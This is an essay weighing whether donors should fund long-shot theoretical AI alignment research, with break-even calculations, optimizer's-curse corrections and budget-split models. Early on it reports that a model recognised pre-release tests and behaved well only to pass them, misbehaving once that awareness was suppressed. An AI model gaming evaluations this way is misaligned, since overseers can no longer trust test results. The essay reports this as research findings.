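# Funding long-shot theoretical research in AI alignment: expected value, diversification and the record of grants

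## What theoretical alignment research is and why its funding is disputed

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than people. Most alignment researchers experiment on existing AI models by changing how a model learns, testing how it behaves, or studying the activity inside it. A few dozen others use mathematics to study what an agent is, what it means to have a goal, and where concepts come from. They hope for answers that will still hold for systems nobody has built yet. Most of these theorists live on grants, and even people who think advanced AI is dangerous disagree about whether the grants are a good use of money.

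### An experiment and a theorem

In 2025 Anthropic ran alignment tests on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release and recorded a misbehaviour rate of 0%. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them, not because it was perfectly aligned. Within the same pre-release audit, Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that tracked its awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction and ran the tests again, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

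Remedies can come just as fast. Jan Leike writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that his colleagues at Anthropic made extra training material to counter one family of failures, harmful acts by models working as agents. The rate of those failures has been essentially zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards. His team also uses AI auditors that try to provoke bad behaviour, and by that measure Anthropic's models became much more aligned between May and November 2025.

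A theoretical project need not involve any particular model. Much of this work is called agent foundations, which is mathematical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. It is meant to apply to any sufficiently capable AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out and promoted the programme.

A formal account of human values needs a formal account of high-level things such as apples, music and families, because people value these rather than particular arrangements of particles. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review by Leon Lang and two co-authors, lists this among four reasons why a theory of abstraction might help with alignment.

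The natural abstraction hypothesis, a conjecture by the researcher John Wentworth, is that different minds learning about the same world will tend to form the same high-level concepts. For example, a mouse fleeing a cat has to track where the cat is and which way it is moving, but can ignore the motion of each hair, because effects that small are lost before they reach the mouse. A person or a robot watching the cat would benefit from tracking the same things. If the hypothesis is right, an advanced AI will contain concepts that people can recognise and can hope to find. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, part of a 2025 survey of the field, put the number of full-time researchers on the topic at between one and ten.

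Wentworth's main mathematical result so far, with David Lorell, concerns what they call a natural latent. Given two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, a variable L that nobody observes directly is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given L, so that P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L). Whatever the two parts have to do with each other goes through L.
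- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out L, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

Suppose somebody rolls a loaded die 1,000 times. Many sixes in the first 500 rolls are a reason to expect many in the last 500, but for someone who already knows the die's bias, the first 500 rolls don't help predict the rest. Either half alone also gives nearly the same estimate of the bias. These two properties make the bias, approximately, a natural latent.

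The definition is interesting because of a theorem about translation that Wentworth and Lorell (2025) proved in *Natural Latents*. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables, each of which satisfies mediation. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever variable he has picked, if and only if hers is a natural latent. She needs redundancy because Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given X₁. Alice's variable must then be computable from X₁ alone. Bob could also have used X₂, so her variable must be computable from X₂ alone as well. Redundancy is also sufficient, because X₁ and X₂ are related only through Bob's variable, so his variable determines anything that they both reveal.

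The result still holds when the conditions are met with small errors, which matters because most interesting natural latents are approximate. Some pairs of X₁ and X₂ have no natural latent at all.

### From the theorem to a safer system

This theorem does not make any AI safer by itself. Wentworth describes the remaining steps in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025). Researchers would first need to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts reliably. They would then look for a good target among those concepts and direct the AI's planning at it, which he calls retargeting the search. The plan would fail if the natural abstraction hypothesis is false, if nobody makes it precise or applies it to real models, or if developers do not use the results, and each of these is possible.

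The evidence that minds converge is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell cite a 2024 argument by Minyoung Huh and colleagues that neural networks are converging on common internal representations. Lang and his co-authors collected results on both sides, including a case in which networks with the same architecture and data still learned different representations. According to *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026), most later results suggest that some convergence can sometimes be found between models trained for a similar task, but its extent is unclear. Today's models also all learn from text and photographs made by humans, so their agreement may reflect this shared material more than the world it depicts. And the concepts that matter most for alignment may be the least natural ones. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* suggested that "love" and "humor"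 depend on how human minds in particular work. If so, an AI could share our concept of a tree and still lack those concepts.

Work on making the hypothesis precise is further along, but much is still missing. The theorem covers what information two agents share, but not how each encodes it. Lang and his co-authors give the example of a cryptographic scrambling that destroys no information but that nobody can undo in practice. Two minds could therefore share a concept in the theorem's sense even if translating between them were infeasible. The choice of variables matters too. If two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right, their positions carry redundant information, but the redundancy vanishes when a physicist describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Those criticisms date from 2023, before most of the work on natural latents,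 but Wentworth's 2025 update still lists representation as an open problem, along with the laws that connect high-level variables to one another. Theory of this kind can also turn out to be wrong. Wentworth could not prove one theorem he had hoped to prove in 2022, and he later told Lang and his co-authors that he put the chance that it was false at 80%.

Applying any of it to real models is harder still. Wentworth calls the question of how a network comes to represent the structure of its environment "wide open". In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which works directly on large models, moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely because even coming close still seemed far out of reach.

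Retargeting presupposes that an AI keeps its goal in something like a separate, replaceable part. Another commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* argued that people plan quite competently for goals they only imagine having, which suggests that the planning machinery is separable from the goals. A sceptic replied by asking what small edit to a person's brain would keep them working on one problem in number theory for fifty years while leaving them able to ask which questions are worth asking. Neither argument settles whether planning and goals would be separable in an AI that nobody has built. Even a method that worked would have to compete with the easy fixes Leike describes, at developers racing one another to release.

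If each of the four steps had an even chance, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a one in sixteen chance of holding. These numbers are only an illustration, and they leave out what theory might be worth even if the full plan fails. Lang and his co-authors point out that knowing whether the hypothesis is true would show researchers which other lines of work to back, but they suspect that experiments on existing networks will answer that question sooner than theory will. Wentworth expects the hypothesis to hold but doesn't think that would be a reason to relax. He has given only about a 10% chance that it holds and ordinary training then turns out to be enough.

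### Streetlighting

Wentworth also thinks that most of his field avoids the problems that matter. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) opens with the joke about the drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where the light is. He argues that alignment researchers likewise pick problems they can make progress on over problems that stand between humanity and survival, which he calls streetlighting.

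Wentworth's explanation is mostly about selection. Two newcomers each spend a few months on a problem. One picks a hard problem, correctly learns that she can't make progress on it, and moves to policy work or loses her funding for lack of results. The other picks something easier, produces a small, tangible result, and stays. Funders can see his progress, but they can hardly measure whether it bears on anything important. Over some years, the field fills with people like him. Wentworth also gives a psychological explanation: researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem, don't see how to approach it, and flinch away to an easier version. His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical background of a physics postdoc, though he adds that theorists are not the only ones who can make progress on hard problems.

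This argument is weaker than it sounds. Wentworth says he takes the charge as given and leaves the case for it to other posts, and he concedes that under his own model the easy problems could be the right ones. His account of how a field could drift to the wrong problems without its researchers noticing is useful, but it is not evidence that alignment has done so. One later reviewer of the essay called much of the supposed streetlighting "correct prioritization by tractability". A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* drew a parallel with language research, where an older school lost the argument after insisting for years that neural networks captured only the surface of language.

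The main reply to Wentworth is that theory lacks the feedback that experiments supply. Experimenters usually find out when they are wrong. A theorist can check a proof, but that doesn't show whether the theorem is about anything that matters, and it is easy to spend years on what another commenter called "a bunch of cool math". Google DeepMind's team draw the same lesson from their own mistakes. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a network's activity into separate, readable features. They judged progress by how accurately the features reconstructed the original activity. The scores improved, but the team learned little about whether the technique was useful. When they tried it on concrete tasks, such as building classifiers that hold up on unfamiliar data, the results were mostly poor, and they cut the work back. They now describe themselves as "skeptical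 of ungrounded long-term bets". An older version of the reply, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, is that basically all progress in deep learning has come from experiment and tinkering, so progress in alignment probably will too.

Wentworth answers that theory has its own feedback. If abstractions are natural, researchers can test the mathematics on ordinary physical systems, for instance by checking that it picks out temperature in a gas. That is a fair test of whether the mathematics describes the world, but a poor test of whether anyone will be able to use it on a neural network. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a different objection, that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. This is true, but it is also true of many people whose theories proved useless, and a funder has to choose among them all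 beforehand.

The better defence of theory is that experimental feedback may run out. Sonnet 4.5's score of 0% was misleading feedback, and the problem came to light only when somebody looked inside the model. Leike, who is about as optimistic as anyone in the field, says that current methods depend on people being able to read and understand what a model does, and that many of these methods will no longer work in the same way once people cannot. He considers aligning such systems an unsolved problem. He proposes building an AI that is as good as people at alignment research, but whose work people can still check, and having it take over the harder problem.

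Whether this is reassuring depends a good deal on how many attempts developers will get. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can learn from many failures, and contrasts him with MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears there is too little time for trial and error. If Garriga-Alonso is right, experiments will find most of the faults, so theory is a useful extra. But somebody will need an argument that holds before the test if Yudkowsky is right, and experiments on weaker models may not provide one.

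### Who pays

Foundations, individual philanthropists, pooled funds, governments and AI companies all fund alignment research. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Pooled funds collect money from several donors and pass it on in grants. Wentworth and Lorell thank one of them, the Long-Term Future Fund, for paying for their work on natural latents. They also thank the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which instead recommends grants for individual philanthropists, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, to make themselves. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for an agent foundations fellowship, where a conversation prompted *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), a critique of Wentworth's hypothesis. Governments fund research through science agencies and bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The companies mostly employ their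 own researchers, and they have an obvious reason to favour experiments over theorems about all possible minds, since a fix for the next model is immediately useful to them.

That leaves much of the theory to donors. One commenter on Wentworth's essay argued that when good work is hard to recognize for years, it is hard to decide whom to fund and hard to persuade others to join in. Some donors accept this and practise hits-based giving, which means backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few will succeed greatly. Others prefer to fund work they can check. A funder with a fixed budget for AI safety has to decide how much, if any, to spend on theory.

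## The expected-value case for funding long shots

A funder calculates a grant's expected value by multiplying the good done in each possible outcome by the chance of that outcome, then adding up the results. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, based his case for long shots on this calculation. His *Hits-based giving* (2016) compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, a funder who wants to do as much good as possible has no reason to prefer either. If the second grant had a 10% chance of preventing 5,100 deaths instead, the funder should choose it, even though it would probably fail.

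The example shows only that a high chance of failure is not in itself a reason to reject a grant. Karnofsky also expected that the best grants would often be long shots. He pointed to a few philanthropic gambles, such as the research behind the Green Revolution and the contraceptive pill, that did enough good to make up for many failures. Venture capital works similarly, since a few companies produce most of the returns. He thought philanthropists were better placed than governments or companies to take this sort of risk.

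The historical cases are weaker evidence than they look, because people remember the gambles that worked. Karnofsky raised this problem in a footnote, and replied that he had drawn his examples from a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists. Two years later he conceded in Wiblin and Harris's *The world’s most intellectual foundation is hiring* (2018), a podcast interview, that the case studies were cherry-picked. They show how large a hit can be, but the expected value also depends on how often hits occur. The comparison with venture capital is also imperfect, because investors eventually learn from their returns which bets succeeded, whereas a donor to alignment theory may never find out.

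### The rules that hits-based giving drops

Karnofsky judged each ordinary rule of careful giving by asking whether it would have discouraged the biggest successes imaginable. Requiring strong evidence does badly on this test because good evidence takes money and sustained effort to collect, so an idea that has plenty of it has usually had plenty of funders too. Deferring to experts also does badly, because early work that changes expert opinion could be a major success. He would still have taken it as a bad sign if no expert agreed with him.

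He also stopped trying to justify every grant fully in writing. He worried that staff would think ahead to the public explanation and avoid anything complicated. Open Philanthropy staff therefore made their case internally, and other people wrote the public version after the decision-makers had approved the basic idea.

The rest is mostly judgement about people. In Karnofsky's ideal grant, a trusted staff member who knows a field deeply is excited about somebody whose unusual approach few others appreciate, and has thoughtful answers when Karnofsky asks what could go wrong. He wanted few people involved in each decision because compromises among many people tend to be defensible but are rarely extraordinary. He accepted that this approach would look overconfident to outsiders and would sometimes be overconfident.

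Grants for theory, meaning agent foundations or abstraction research, fit this description closely because the case for them takes a long time to follow and few people can judge the work.

The foundation has since become more cautious. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, published around the time the foundation took its new name in 2025, keeps the example of the 500 and 5,000 deaths. Karnofsky had suspected that much of the best philanthropy is likely to fail, but the foundation now expects many of its grants to perform about as well as predicted. It suspects that its models and intuitions are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and it treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk work. It names several disappointments, including gene-drive research against malaria that has not yet saved any lives. The new version omits the earlier passages on written justification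 and conflicts of interest.

Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, described a similar shift in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. He once expected the most cost-effective grants to be either very safe or very risky, but now thinks they can fall anywhere in between.

Coefficient Giving still does not insist on strong evidence, but it now tries to fund only people with clear goals and "legible outputs", and it turns down a project if it isn't sure what success would look like. This new condition is probably the change that matters most for theorists. A theorist can promise a theorem, which is legible enough, but people disagree about whether the theorem would count as success. Depending on how strictly Coefficient Giving interprets it, the condition could exclude much of agent foundations or admit anyone with a plan to publish.

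### Whether donors still have an advantage

A funder has a comparative advantage in work that it can support by giving up less other work than other funders would. Karnofsky argued that philanthropists have less money than governments and investors but answer to fewer people. Because they do not need a profit or public approval, they can wait decades for a result or back several failures to find one success.

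Private donors are no longer the only funders of abstract work on AI safety, however, because governments now pay for some of the mathematics. The Alignment Project, a fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, in fields including mathematics and learning theory, the study of what a system can learn from data. UK AISI offers up to £1 million per project and put the first round at over £27 million, an average of roughly £450,000 per grant. Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), supports teams working on category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, according to its *Funded projects*.

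But the Alignment Project's selection process is close to what Karnofsky wanted to avoid. The fund received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101, with feasibility and "actionability" among its criteria. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists the research priorities from most theoretical to most empirical, starting with information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, and economic theory and game theory. These are established disciplines with many qualified referees. Agent foundations is not among the theoretical entries. Somebody working on natural latents could apply under information theory, and might succeed, but would have to convince reviewers who are used to different questions.

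Companies have shifted less towards funding theory. OpenAI is helping to pay for mathematics through its £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project, but companies' own schemes tend to support experiments. For example, Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on open-weight models, which is of little use for proving theorems.

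The donors' advantage has therefore narrowed to theory that belongs to no established discipline, which is also the hardest to judge. Karnofsky advised hesitating over any project that looks like a natural fit for another funder, because the donor may only be funding it slightly sooner than the other funder would, or the other funder may have turned it down for good reason. A donor considering a proposal in learning theory should now ask whether the Alignment Project has seen it. A rejection is only weak evidence against the proposal, because the fund rejected more than nine in ten proposals.

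### What a $200,000 grant would have to achieve

Suppose a donor is considering a $200,000 theory grant that will make AI safer only if four steps succeed. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

- The conjecture behind the research is true: 0.3.
- The grantee turns it into a usable theory: 0.2.
- Somebody gets the theory to work on real AI models: 0.3.
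- Developers adopt the result: 0.3.

Multiplying these gives a 0.54% chance of success, so the $200,000 grant breaks even if success is worth about $37 million ($200,000 ÷ 0.0054). Only the difference the grant makes counts towards that figure. If somebody else would have found the same theory a year later, the grant's benefit is having the theory a year earlier.

For a donor worried about catastrophe, success would not have to achieve much to be worth $37 million. Berger says that well-studied health programmes can save a life for around $5,000, so the same money could save about 7,400 people. In *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat (2018)*, Karnofsky guessed that Open Philanthropy could spend more than $10 billion on technology for developing vaccines and treatments quickly, at a cost of about $245 trillion for each human extinction prevented. At that price, the theory grant is worth making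 if success would lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 6.6 million. A donor who thinks success would lower it by one in a thousand must conclude that the grant is thousands of times better than the vaccine technology. Karnofsky called his figure "really wild", and such a large difference is a reason to check the inputs more carefully.

The inputs matter a great deal, as these variations on the same $200,000 grant show.

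| Change to the assumptions | Chance of success | Value needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54% | $37 million |
| Chance of a usable theory is 0.4, not 0.2 | 1.08% | $19 million |
| Chance of a usable theory is 0.05, not 0.2 | 0.135% | $148 million |
| A fifth step, also at 0.3: the result arrives in time | 0.16% | $123 million |
| All four probabilities are twice as high | 8.6% | $2.3 million |
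| All four probabilities are half as high | 0.034% | $593 million |

Nobody can reliably tell a 0.2 chance of a usable theory from a 0.05 chance, yet the expected value is four times higher with the first figure than with the second. A donor who already likes the project is likely to be a little too hopeful about every step, and these errors multiply. The last two rows differ by a factor of 256. Forgetting a step also distorts the estimate, and the mistake is hard to notice because the calculation looks just as complete without it.

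### Why high estimates are usually too high

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), five years before he made the case for hits, Karnofsky warned against taking such numbers at face value. He had met many people who thought that charities working against human extinction must be the best ones to support, because the stakes were so high that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough. He believed they were making a basic mistake about evidence.

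One of his examples is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging five stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly trust the older one. He describes a beer-rating website that handles this problem by treating each beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66. With the same rule and average, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

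Grants don't come with review counts, but a funder can make the same adjustment using variances, which measure how widely a set of numbers is spread. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote up the analysis for GiveWell. The corrected estimate is

m + [t² ÷ (t² + s²)] × (x − m)

where x is the funder's estimate for the project, m is the average value of projects of that kind, t² is the variance of their true values, and s² is the variance of the error in the estimate. The fraction in square brackets is the share of the gap between x and m that the funder should believe. The formula assumes that true values and errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.

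Suppose the average project does 1 unit of good per dollar, t² is 1, and a funder estimates 10 units per dollar for each of two proposals, an experiment and a theory project. The experiment's estimate has an error variance of 1, so the funder should count half of the gap between the estimate and the average, which gives 1 + ½ × 9 = 5.5. The theory project's estimate has an error variance of 8, so the funder should count only a ninth of the gap, which gives 1 + 1/9 × 9 = 2. The theory project would need a raw estimate of 41.5 to match the experiment's adjusted estimate.

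Estimates of the value of theory grants are surely noisier than those for experiments. They rest on a series of guessed probabilities and a guessed payoff, while someone judging a proposed experiment can at least look at how similar experiments turned out. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* made the same point about AI safety research in general, whose value is far more uncertain than the short-term benefit of giving poor people cash. The commenter argued that when the reliability of estimates differs that much, a funder who simply ranks the options by estimated value can predictably choose the wrong one.

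Claiming an enormous payoff doesn't strengthen the case for funding if the uncertainty grows along with the claim. GiveWell worked through an example where the values of possible actions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Somebody estimates that one action is worth X, with a standard error of X, so its true value could easily be 0 or 2X. The corrected estimate is X ÷ (X² + 1), which reduces a claim of 10 to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001.

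Choosing among many proposals adds a further bias, which Smith and Winkler (2006) identified in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest one is probably too high. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a funder choosing among 30 charities. Half were well-evidenced and half were speculative. The two groups were equally good on average, but the errors in the speculative charities' estimates were four times as widely spread. The top-ranked charity was speculative 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. The funder would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative half. After titotal corrected the estimates for this bias, the funder picked a well-evidenced charity 90% of the time and chose correctly between the two groups' top-ranked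 charities 75% of the time. The bias also affects funders who reason informally instead of using spreadsheets. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) describes a donor comparing groups this way and finds the same conditions that produce the bias.

I think the best answer on behalf of theory is already in the formula.

The size of the correction depends on t² as well as s², and titotal gave both groups of charities the same spread of true values. Hits-based giving assumes that long shots differ enormously in how much good they do. If t² is 8 for theory projects, the funder should again believe half of the gap, and the corrected value rises back to 5.5. titotal also notes that a few extremely good projects would weaken the curse, while a few extremely large errors would make it worse. Karnofsky's two articles are therefore compatible if the true values of theory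 projects vary more than the errors in funders' guesses. This is very hard to check because nobody observes the true values.

The choice of m is also debatable. A theory project could be grouped with alignment grants, with mathematics or with charitable donations in general, and GiveWell admits that any such choice is hard to justify formally. If the average theory project achieves nothing, m is 0, and the estimate for the theory grant in the example falls from 2 to 1.1.

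Some discount is still better than none. GiveWell multiplies its estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13, because the main evidence that they raise incomes comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. A conjecture with no experiment behind it probably deserves at least as large a discount. But the discount only pulls an estimate towards the average, so a project that starts above the average stays above it. Theory falls behind projects with better evidence, but a funder who has run out of those could still reasonably pay for it. Commenting on *The best cause will disappoint you*, Berger said the optimiser's curse was an issue for Coefficient Giving too, and one reason he likes to divide money among several worldviews.

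### Grants that nobody can prove wrong

A funder who expects to fail can defend almost any grant by naming a large enough payoff, and no failure counts against the funder's judgement. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposes a study to count the successes. This is a reasonable test for grants with a 10% chance of success. If that estimate were right, 20 such grants would produce no hits only 12% of the time, so a record with no hits would count against the funder's estimates. The test hardly works for theory grants with a 0.54% chance. Even if every estimate were exactly right, 50 of them would produce no success 76% of the time, so the record could hardly distinguish a funder with accurate estimates from one whose estimates were far too high.

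Any useful check on a grant has to test results that come before its final effect. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that by 2018 Open Philanthropy was asking staff to make numerical predictions about proposed grants, to say how and when they would know how the work was going, and to give the best case against each grant. Coefficient Giving says that its staff track their forecasts over time. For a theory grant, staff could predict whether the grantee will prove a particular theorem within two years, or whether researchers outside the grantee's circle will use it.

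Predictions of this kind would expose a funder who consistently overrates grantees, which answers part of the objection. They would not show whether the theorems matter for AI. Google DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders is a warning about intermediate targets, because the scores improved but the team learned little.

### Funding friends

Karnofsky was unusually frank about conflicts of interest. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective giving, and some of his staff had even closer ties to the people they might fund. If he had asked friends not to advise him or seek grants, he would have lost the opinions he valued most. Since a few projects might account for most of the good a funder does, he thought avoiding these conflicts was not worth losing even one such project. Open Philanthropy instead had staff disclose relevant relationships to the decision-makers, look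 for the best counterarguments, and seek the views of colleagues without such ties. In August 2017 it stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with the organisations it worked with.

He argued that conflicts of interest would be a major problem for a funder looking for the best-evidenced grants, but that the drawbacks were less clear for one looking for hits. This seems backwards, because friendship can more easily sway a decision that rests on personal judgement than one where an outsider can check the evidence for a friend's project. The correction for noisy estimates doesn't remove the problem, because it deals with errors that are as likely to be low as high, and people rarely underrate their friends.

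Karnofsky is right that a blanket ban would sacrifice a lot in a field of a few dozen people, many of whom know one another. Requiring someone without ties to make the final decision would sacrifice much less, as would disclosing the relationship publicly, which Open Philanthropy had done before. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it will immediately donate any equity it gets from its impact investments in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. This policy limits the foundation's financial stake in those companies but does not address friendships.

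### Theory that makes AI more dangerous

The worst outcome considered so far is wasting $200,000. But a good theory of agency or abstraction might also help developers build more capable AI before anybody knows how to make it safe. Karnofsky recommended looking at the worst plausible case as well as the best. Coefficient Giving still does this, and aims for projects whose worst case is acceptable.

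The break-even calculation can include possible harm. The first three steps give a 1.8% chance that the theory works on real models. Suppose that developers would then have a 0.3 chance of adopting it for safety, as before, and a 0.6 chance of using it to speed up dangerous capabilities, because that use is more profitable. The harm is then twice as likely as the benefit. If the harm would be a tenth as large as the benefit, the value needed to break even rises from $37 million to about $46 million, which hardly affects the case for the grant. If it would be half as large, the expected harm cancels the expected benefit, and the grant cannot break even however large the benefit would be.

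One may well be right to reply that deep learning advances by tinkering, so a few theorists are unlikely to speed it up, but anyone who says so has to explain why the same theorists would do better at alignment. A more convincing reply would depend on the particular result. A method for reading an AI's concepts is useful mainly to people who want to check what it is doing, although they could also use it to improve the system. Wentworth's retargeting of the search would work for any goal the developers chose. Before paying for such a result, a donor can ask who else would want it and ask the grantee how they would decide whether to publish.

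## Dividing a budget among research agendas with few researchers

A break-even calculation applies to one grant at a time, but a foundation has to divide a whole budget. It might give theory a share even if it thinks experiments are the better bet. Coefficient Giving divides its money among causes as different as farm animal welfare and global health, a policy it calls worldview diversification.

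### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky, in *Worldview Diversification (2016)*, defined a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. People with different worldviews can disagree about facts, morality, or how to handle uncertainty. His clearest example compared malaria prevention with campaigns against cages for hens. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could prevent the loss of a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns could buy the equivalent of a year of a hen's life for about a cent. The campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar if the two years matter equally, but no good if hens don't suffer in a way that matters morally. Only a narrow range of views about hens would make the two causes about equal.

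This looks like a reason to choose the best worldview and spend the whole budget on it, and Karnofsky took that argument seriously. Investors diversify partly because they fear ruin, but a foundation isn't ruined when its grants achieve nothing. It can be risk-neutral, caring only about the expected amount of good and not about how widely the results might vary.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, a later page that draws on the essay, gives two main replies. The one the foundation finds most compelling is that some values are incommensurable, so there may be no shared scale for comparing sparing hens with saving children, and no neutral way to decide who is right. The foundation therefore divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and accepts that it will not maximise its impact by any single standard. Karnofsky had made a related argument that if people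 with different values struck a deal before knowing which of them would be rich, they might well agree that whoever got the money should put some of it into the others' favourite causes.

The second reply is that returns diminish. Karnofsky guessed that for causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, once a funder was giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would do only about twice as much good. On that assumption, if one of ten worldviews did five times as much good as each of the others with the same money, splitting a budget equally among all ten would do 5 + 9 = 14 units of good, while spending it all on the best one would do 2 × 5 = 10.

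### What carries over to alignment

All of these examples compare different causes. Theoretical alignment research and experiments on AI models belong to the same cause, and under Coefficient Giving's current scheme both fall within one worldview, which focuses on preventing global catastrophes.

The argument from values therefore mostly fails here. A theorist and an experimenter both want advanced AI to be safe, but they disagree about what will work. Their agendas can be compared by how much each reduces the chance of catastrophe. The imagined agreement no longer makes sense either. If the theorist came into money and funded experiments only out of fairness, she would, in her own view, be leaving both of them in more danger. She would have a better reason to fund them if she took the experimenter's disagreement as evidence that she might be wrong.

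Funders can still disagree about method. Two funders with the same facts can rank theoretical research differently because one discounts noisy estimates more heavily, and no experiment on a neural network can determine how large the discount should be. A foundation that finds both approaches reasonable could set aside some money for each. Differences in values also matter if one agenda mainly reduces everyday harms from current models and the other mainly reduces the risk of extinction.

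Karnofsky also hoped that work in ten very different causes would either produce at least one visible success or show the foundation that it was doing something wrong. Funding rival alignment agendas offers much less of this benefit, because if no catastrophe happens, nobody may ever know which agenda prevented it, or whether any of them did.

That leaves diminishing returns to do most of the work.

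### How much a split is worth

Suppose a funder has 10 units of money. Spending x on experiments does 3√x units of good and spending y on theory does √y, so experiments do three times as much good as theory for the same money. The funder wants to maximise 3√x + √y with x + y = 10.

At the best split, the last dollar spent on each agenda does the same amount of good. If experiments get x units and theory gets y, extra money adds good at a rate of 3 ÷ (2√x) for experiments and 1 ÷ (2√y) for theory. These rates are equal when x = 9y, so experiments should get 9 of the 10 units and theory 1. The total good is then 3√9 + √1 = 10.0, compared with 9.49 if experiments get everything.

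This calculation does not assume that the funder dislikes risk. If returns did not diminish, the funder would be maximising 3x + y and should give theory nothing.

The gain is only about 5%, and it shrinks quickly as the gap between the agendas widens.

| How many times as productive the stronger agenda is | Best share for the weaker one | Gain over funding only the stronger one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally productive) | 50% | 41% |
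| 2 | 20% | 12% |
| 3 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.5% |

A funder who accepts the threefold figure doesn't need to find the exact best share. Giving theory anything from 5% to 20% of the budget comes within about 1% of the best result, and any share up to 36% beats giving it nothing. An even split does only 8.94 units of good, which is worse than giving theory nothing, so diversifying is a poor choice if it means funding the agendas equally.

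Steeper diminishing returns strengthen the case. Under Karnofsky's rule that ten times the money does twice the good, and with the same threefold advantage for experiments, theory's best share rises to about 17% and the gain to about 14%. But his rule was a guess about whole causes, and nobody has measured how quickly returns diminish in alignment theory.

The square-root formula also makes theory look better than it is, because it makes the first dollars enormously productive, while real research has start-up costs. If theory achieves nothing until it has received more than 1 unit, a tenth of the budget, the funder does better not to fund it.

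The case for spreading money depends on diminishing returns, even when it is uncertain which option is best. In a footnote, Karnofsky supposed that one of his ten worldviews, nobody knows which, was really worth 1,000 units and another was worth nothing. Spreading the money then does nearly five times as much good as backing the apparent favourite. But that advantage depends on his assumption that ten times the money does only twice the good. If it did ten times the good, backing the favourite would be worth 1,040 units in expectation, compared with about 1,008 for spreading the money.

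Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to somebody giving $100, or even $100,000, a year. A small donor's gifts hardly change the returns to either agenda, so the donor should look at how the whole field spends its money. In the example, if other funders have already given 9.8 units to experiments and 0.2 to theory, the next dollar given to theory does 2.3 times as much good as the next dollar given to experiments, so the donor should give only to theory. If other funders have given theory 2 units, the donor should give only to experiments.

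### Whether theory works when experiments fail

The example adds up the good done by each agenda as if neither affected the other. It is often more realistic to assume that one success is enough. If experimenters find a way to make advanced AI safe, a theory that does the same thing adds little. Theory's contribution is then the probability that it works and the empirical approach fails.

Suppose empirical work has a 60% chance of success and theory a 2% chance. For the third row below, suppose also that there is a 60% chance that alignment is easy and a 40% chance that it is hard. If it is easy, empirical work succeeds 90% of the time and theory 3%. If it is hard, the figures are 15% and 0.5%. The overall chances are still 60% and 2%. All these numbers are illustrative.

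| Relation between the two agendas | Chance that theory works, given that empirical work fails | What theory adds |
|---|---|---|
| Theory works only where empirical work fails | 5% | 2% |
| Independent | 2% | 0.8% |
| Both depend on how hard the problem is | 0.9% | 0.35% |
| Theory works only where empirical work succeeds | 0% | 0% |

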